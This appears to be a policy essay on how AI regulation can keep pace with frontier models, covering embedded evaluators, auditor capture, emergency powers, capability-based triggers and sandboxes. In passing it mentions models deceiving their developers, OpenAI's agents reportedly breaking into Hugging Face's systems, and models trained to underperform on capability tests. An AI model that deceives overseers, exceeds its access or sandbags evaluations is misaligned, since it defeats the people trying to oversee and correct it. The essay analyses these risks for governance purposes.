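Transluce cannot publish findings about the models the public knows least about. Embedded evaluators can examine systems that a company never sells and that rules on release would not cover. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its developers, it can tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it cannot tell the public or a regulator through its published report.

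Evaluators have nonetheless disagreed with companies in public. In August, Anthropic judged that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. In a second review published in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

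The formal terms only roughly predict what a company will suppress. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. However, it heavily redacted METR's November study of research speed, probably because that subject matters more to competitors.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes the evaluators sound more powerful than they are. A bank cannot refuse an examiner, and the examiner's agency can order it to change its behaviour. METR can publish more than a bank examiner usually can, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Even with its legal powers, the Federal Reserve did not force Silicon Valley Bank to fix serious weaknesses in time, though its examiners had identified them before the bank failed in 2023.

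Embedded evaluation started much faster than a typical regulation. OpenAI announced its assessors about nine weeks after Altman's promise. But developers can refuse embedded evaluation, and those that accept it decide how far it goes.

### Can companies pick the weakest overseer?

Having several overseers can make matters worse if companies can choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a more generous competitor. A US Senate investigation reported in 2011 that more than 90% of the top ratings given in 2006 and 2007 to securities backed by risky home loans were later downgraded to junk. The US government officially recognised the main agencies, but that did not keep their standards high.

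Regulatory markets could have the same problem. The threat of losing a licence should deter private regulators from being too lenient, but only if officials can detect the leniency. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, they might not detect it for decades.

American states are less exposed to this risk than private regulators, because a state's laws generally apply to any company that does business there, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. A developer that moves from California to Texas still has to follow SB 53 if it wants to serve Californians, and few companies would give up a market of about 39 million people. Companies have more to gain by lobbying Congress to replace strict state laws with a weak national one than by moving.

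Embedded evaluators depend more directly on the companies they examine. OpenAI chose its assessors and must approve the people Transluce sends. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

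Money is another source of pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, but says the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with several contributors, neither of which is available yet. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

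An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes can work. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were really above it. In the experiment, auditors were instead assigned to some factories at random and paid from a common fund, and their readings were rechecked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

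Rechecking auditors' work would be harder for AI, because checking whether a model hides its intentions is much harder than checking a chimney. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a shared fund could still remove much of their reason to please the company they audit. But somebody would need the power to make a company accept its assigned auditor, and at present Anthropic and OpenAI can both refuse.

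## Can a central regulator be made faster?

A remedy for regulatory lag has to address the stage that causes the delay. More incident reports would not have sped up the repeal of the Delaney Clause, because experts already knew it was obsolete. Faster rulemaking would not help an agency that does not know about a dangerous model.

### Three American plans

In late 2026, American politicians proposed several plans that would speed up different parts of the process. On November 19, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,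 2026). States could set stricter rules.

Under Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, federal experts would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish these standards.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, called for an expert report by November 16. Governor Newsom's office published the report two days late. A press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the report's main recommendations: state safety standards, independent checks throughout a model's life, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that a policy director at LawAI described the power to cap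 self-improvement as a ban. Such a power is weaker than a ban because a later governor may choose not to use it.

| Plan | Main mechanism | Lag it would mainly shorten | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports, testers assigned by the government, emergency power | Recognition and decision | Outline published, sponsors still writing the bill |
| Kelly's framework | Hazard levels with safeguards attached | Decision and application | Proposal that Congress has not passed |
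| Newsom's expert report | State standards, continuous checks, shutdown orders | Recognition and decision | Recommendations, with state lawmakers drafting bills |

### Finding problems sooner

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How much officials learn depends on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents once broke into Hugging Face's systems, and this would have been reportable as a loss of control only if someone was hurt. Governor Newsom asked his experts to consider a wider definition, and they recommended more reporting.

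Companies have reasons to keep loss-of-control incidents quiet. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. By contrast, an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would add civil penalties for near misses, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Fining a company for failing to report a near miss would encourage reporting, but fining it for the near miss itself would give its staff a reason not to report it.

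Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they cannot replace testing before release. Kornbluh writes that under the SAFE AI Act, testers assigned by the government would check a model before its release or before broad use inside the company. The company could not pick a lenient tester, a safeguard that mattered a good deal in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Including internal use would also cover models that never go on sale.

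Massachusetts could act before Congress. Its Senate voted in July for a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the most capable models for catastrophic risk. But the provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version doesn't include it. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators have had the bill since July 30 and that it will fail if the two chambers do not agree by January 5.

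A single test before release also misses any changes the company makes afterwards. Newsom's experts therefore want oversight to continue through training, development and deployment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked this way for decades and stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They can enter whenever they like, unlike the evaluators at AI companies, who have been admitted by agreement. The commission reassigns inspectors after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff.

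### Broad duties and expert detail

Legislatures are slow partly because they try to settle technical questions themselves. They can instead write a general duty into the statute and leave the detail to specialists, who can revise it without a new law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one version of this approach, which Senate negotiators were working on in September. Their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

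Kelly's hazard levels are based on the four biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which range from harmless bacteria on an open bench to Ebola in a sealed room. When a new virus appears, specialists assign it to a level, and that level's precautions apply at once. Kelly wants NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies to assign levels in the same way to AI that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or that could escape human control.

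Courts could still slow a regulator down. The Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies in 2024, but it accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion over a question. A new AI law would need to grant that discretion explicitly, or companies would spend years arguing about what a hazard level may include.

### Deadlines that cannot be ignored

Many laws give agencies deadlines, and agencies often miss them. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency 18 months to write its main rules on hazardous waste, but the agency took about three and a half years. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the agency had met only 14% of the deadlines in environmental statutes. Campaigners could sue, but a court would usually set a later date.

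Congress tried a stronger measure in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984, which set out what would happen if the EPA did nothing. Lawyers call such a provision a hammer. For each group of wastes, the law set a date on which companies would have to stop burying the waste or pouring it into pits. If the EPA had set a treatment standard by then, companies could keep burying waste that met it. Otherwise, the ban applied automatically.

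The EPA published its standards for solvents and dioxins on November 7, 1986, one day before the ban was due. It signed the last large set on May 8, 1990, the day of the final deadline. In between, it left many wastes without standards. A milder default applied to those wastes until 1990, which let companies use a landfill only if it met certain technical requirements and no practical treatment was available. The EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years where the country had too few treatment plants, and it did so several times.

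The hammer worked largely because it changed what companies wanted, much as pre-market approval does. Delay would have left waste producers with nowhere to put their waste, so they needed the EPA to finish. But the agency's haste also led to setbacks in court. A federal court told it in 1989 to explain its solvent standards better, and a 1992 ruling struck down parts of the 1990 rule.

Kornbluh wants any new AI agency to work under firm deadlines with automatic defaults of this kind. The choice of default would matter more than the date. If Kelly's experts missed their six-month deadline, a strict default might forbid developers to release any model more capable than those already on sale. Companies would press hard for the standards, but an official who wanted to stop AI could do so by not finishing them. A mild default might make each developer's own safety plan binding, which would be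 safer for the industry but put less pressure on anyone to finish the standards.

A default cannot guarantee a good standard, because an administration that opposes regulation can publish a weak one on time. Deadlines also have no effect until the law that sets them is passed. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would set up a federal testing programme within 90 days of enactment, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would also require the government to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes the options, which go as far as nationalisation. Congress has not passed the bill, so neither deadline has taken effect.

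### Emergency powers

Even a six-month deadline is too long if a model is already doing damage. Newsom's experts would let California order an immediate shutdown, and the SAFE AI Act would give the federal government a similar power. Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough.

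Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government step in when 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. A numerical threshold makes arbitrary orders harder to defend in court, but applying it still requires judgement, because somebody has to forecast how many people an AI model might kill. A danger that would kill 40 people would also fall below the death threshold.

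A time limit may protect against abuse better than a precise trigger, though the June order against Anthropic had no time limit. A US federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. If shutdown orders worked like that, officials could act on weak evidence for two weeks and would then have to justify themselves.

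The company also has to be able to carry out the order. Hospitals and banks may depend on the model, and an untested shutdown could break their systems too. Under a proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the biggest AI companies would have to maintain an off switch for their strongest models. Newsom's experts also want companies to prove that the switch works. Neither idea helps with copies of an open-weight model.

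### Duties that start with a test result

Legislators can make a rule apply on the day it is needed by tying it to what a model can do. Under a capability trigger, a developer tests its model, and extra duties apply if the score is high enough, without anyone writing a new rule. Such a test measures danger more directly than the EU's computing threshold.

Tests can also misclassify models. Suppose that extra safeguards apply to any model that completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model with a long-run success rate of 55% should qualify, but by chance it would fall short in about 21% of tests. Lowering the threshold to 40% cuts that risk to about 2%. But a weaker model, with a long-run success rate of 45%, would then trigger the safeguards about 79% of the time instead of 32%. Using more tasks would reduce both errors, but good tasks are expensive to write, and a developer can cheat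 under either threshold by training its model to do badly on the test.

Some dangers have no accepted test yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules on the grounds that its most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that nobody has developed. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that states should therefore license private testers, because the licences would draw money and talent into the work. That is plausible, but it means the triggers would be least reliable in their first years. Hacking is the best place to start, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded.

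Governments can also save time by preparing before a law passes. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said on December 1 he would sign an order the following week. The order would let state agencies start their administrative work on AI bills that he expected to pass within months. If preparation takes eight months and the legislature takes four, doing both at once saves four months. The risk is that the bill changes while agencies prepare, as the AI Act did while Europeans were writing standards for it.

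California shows why preparation matters. In September Newsom signed two laws, one on certifying independent AI verifiers and one on registering AI auditors. His order told officials to hurry but still gave them until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until December 2027 to set up the scheme for auditors. The new bills depend mainly on Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly with the legislature after taking office in January.

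### Trials under relaxed rules

Regulators can learn about a product by letting a few customers use it under supervision. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time while the regulator relaxes some of its rules. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2*, distinguishes this from a pilot, in which the regulator tests a new rule.

Most of the evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted companies in groups. Each company had to show that its idea was new and could benefit consumers. It then tested the idea on a limited number of customers, typically for about six months. The authority received 146 applications for the first two groups and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. It reported that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group continued towards a wider launch.

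Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied the sandbox's effect on investment in a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. They compared companies that had entered the sandbox with similar ones that entered later or not at all. Companies raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering. Because the authority chose which companies to admit, some of that increase may reflect its skill at picking good ones, though comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem.

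These results are encouraging for start-ups but provide little evidence about regulatory lag, because the economists measured funding and not whether customers came to less harm or the authority wrote better rules sooner. Utah is a small but more relevant example. Its AI policy office opened in July 2024 with a programme for supervised trials and took mental health chatbots as its first subject. The state had a law on those chatbots in force by May 2025.

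The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. Sandboxes suit AI systems whose harm grows with the number of users, such as a hiring tool or a hospital note-taker. If a trial with 200 job applicants goes badly, the company can apologise, pay compensation and review the decisions by hand. Limiting access to 200 people does not make a model safe if it can help one of them design a virus, and nobody can end a trial once the model's weights are published.

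### Regulators that use AI

Officials already use AI for some of the slow work. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort the public's answers to consultations into themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Since 2025, FDA staff have used AI to summarise documents and help review scientific evidence. One senior official said that tasks which had taken three days now took minutes, but employees told CNN that the agency's assistant had invented studies.

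There are few careful measurements of how much time AI saves government staff. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, participants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

Faster paperwork would also shorten only part of a rulemaking. If sorting comments takes 40 of the 401 days in a typical major rule and AI cuts that to two, the rule arrives about 9% sooner. Officials still have to decide what to do, and the White House and the courts still have to review the rule.

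ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that rules only had to be good enough. *AI in Government*, a post on Schneier on Security, warns that plans to have AI rewrite government rules on a massive scale are a way to consolidate power, but adds that another administration could put the same technology to better use.

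In 2026, contributors to the magazine Pax Machina debated whether AI would make agencies better as well as busier. Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *AGI's Bureaucratic Future* that bureaucracy is society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale. He argued that AI could improve each of these functions and make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine.

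Broughel (2026) replied in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that agencies are held back less by poor information than by officials' incentives, which AI would not change. Agencies often decide first and explain afterwards, and AI could help them produce a longer and more polished explanation for the same decision.

He also expects AI to damage the information agencies receive. An expert comment on a proposed rule used to take time and money, so it showed that the sender knew something and had a stake in the result. AI lets anyone produce a comment that sounds expert. If officials can't tell which are informed, they will discount them all, and people with real knowledge will stop writing. Fake comments were a problem even before this. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated.

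Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help put pressure on agencies, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions directly. For example, a journalist could have AI compare every comment on a rule with the agency's answers and list the objections the agency ignored.

The record of American agencies partly supports each of them. Potter found that agencies time their rules to suit politics, and more computing power would not change that. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is short of skilled labour, which AI can partly replace. AI will therefore probably help most where an agency wants to act but lacks the staff. Leaving the technology to the companies would also be unwise. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that very capable AI could produce an overbearing state through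 surveillance, or a weak one that loses its authority to private groups with better AI.

### The price of speed

Quick rules tend to rest on less consultation, and consultation changes rules. Broughel cites a survey by congressional auditors of 52 offices that write federal rules. Almost all of the offices said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes. An agency that cuts the comment period from 60 days to ten will hear mainly from large companies, which have lawyers ready. Some fast rules also fail in court, as the FAA's drone register did.

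Regulatory mistakes can last a long time. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of a fire-safety test for furniture that California adopted in 1975. Manufacturers across the country met it by adding flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. Evidence later linked some of these chemicals to health problems, but California did not replace the test until 2013. By then many companies had built their products around it.

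Dickinson and Frazier would rather have legislators do nothing or rely on the courts. If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier want it to be temporary. A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters have to show that it works. A *sunrise clause* delays a law until certain conditions are met, such as an agency having the skill to enforce it. They also want each law to set out in advance who will review it, by what measures, and what result would lead to its repeal.

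Their case is strongest for technical detail. A computing threshold set in 2023 should not still be in force in 2030 only because nobody got round to changing it. But an expiry date can be dangerous for basic protections. Until July 2023 the US government could require chemical plants to guard against terrorists, under a programme that Congress had to renew. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection held up the extension in the Senate. The programme lapsed and inspectors lost their powers.

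Expiry dates work better when both sides would suffer if the law lapsed. Congress has renewed the drug-review fees of 1992 every five years, because the FDA needs the money and companies want quick decisions. But AI companies could get rid of a duty they dislike by blocking the vote to renew it.

Sunrise clauses have a similar flaw because they reward delay, whereas the hazardous-waste law punished it. If a safety rule cannot start until tests are ready, a company that opposes the rule has no reason to help develop them. A review date alone is also weak. The EPA should have reviewed its 1979 ozone limit within five years, but it did not finish the first review until 1993, after campaigners had sued.

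Legislators could avoid most of these problems by making the duties to test models and report incidents permanent, while letting the thresholds expire every two years. If the agency did not renew a threshold in time, the latest figure recommended by its scientific advisers could take effect.

### An illustration: one capability, two designs

Suppose in January a company finishes a closed model that can shut down a water utility's pumps over the internet. The dates below are invented, but the 13 months the slow agency takes to make a rule is the median for major American rules.

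| Month | Slow design | Fast design |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company runs its own tests and releases the model | Testers assigned by the government find that the model has reached a hazard level, so the safeguards for that level apply |
| February | Criminals begin to experiment with the model | The company releases the model, with identity checks for users who want its hacking abilities |
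| March | The company sees suspicious use and tells nobody | A user gets past the checks, but the water company stops the attack. The developer reports it within 72 hours, and the regulator suspends the hacking abilities for 14 days |
| April | A foreign developer publishes an open model with the same ability | The same foreign model appears |
| May | An attack cuts off a town's water, and the agency starts work on a rule | Experts propose stricter identity checks and ask for comments for 30 days |
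| September | The agency is still drafting its proposal | The stricter checks apply |
| June, second year | The agency publishes its final rule | The stricter checks are still in force |
| December, second year | The rule applies, after six months for companies to adapt | The regulator begins to review the checks, which expire the next month unless it renews them |

The slow design takes 23 months: four to recognise the problem, 13 to decide on a rule and six to apply it. Under the fast design, the closed model has some safeguards from its first day on sale and better ones within eight months. If the testers wrongly judge a harmless model to be dangerous, the public waits a month unnecessarily and some honest security researchers have to prove who they are.

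From April onwards the fast design protects the water company much less, because criminals can use the foreign model. Officials can keep that model off domestic cloud services and warn water companies, and the early test gives them three months to do both. Under the slow design they don't yet know there is anything to warn about.

The fast design also needs its law, hazard levels and testers to be in place before the company finishes its model in January. Suppose legislators passed the law a year earlier and gave experts six months to set the levels. If the experts took 18 months, the levels would arrive in July, and for the six months until then the model would be subject only to whatever default the legislators had written into the law.
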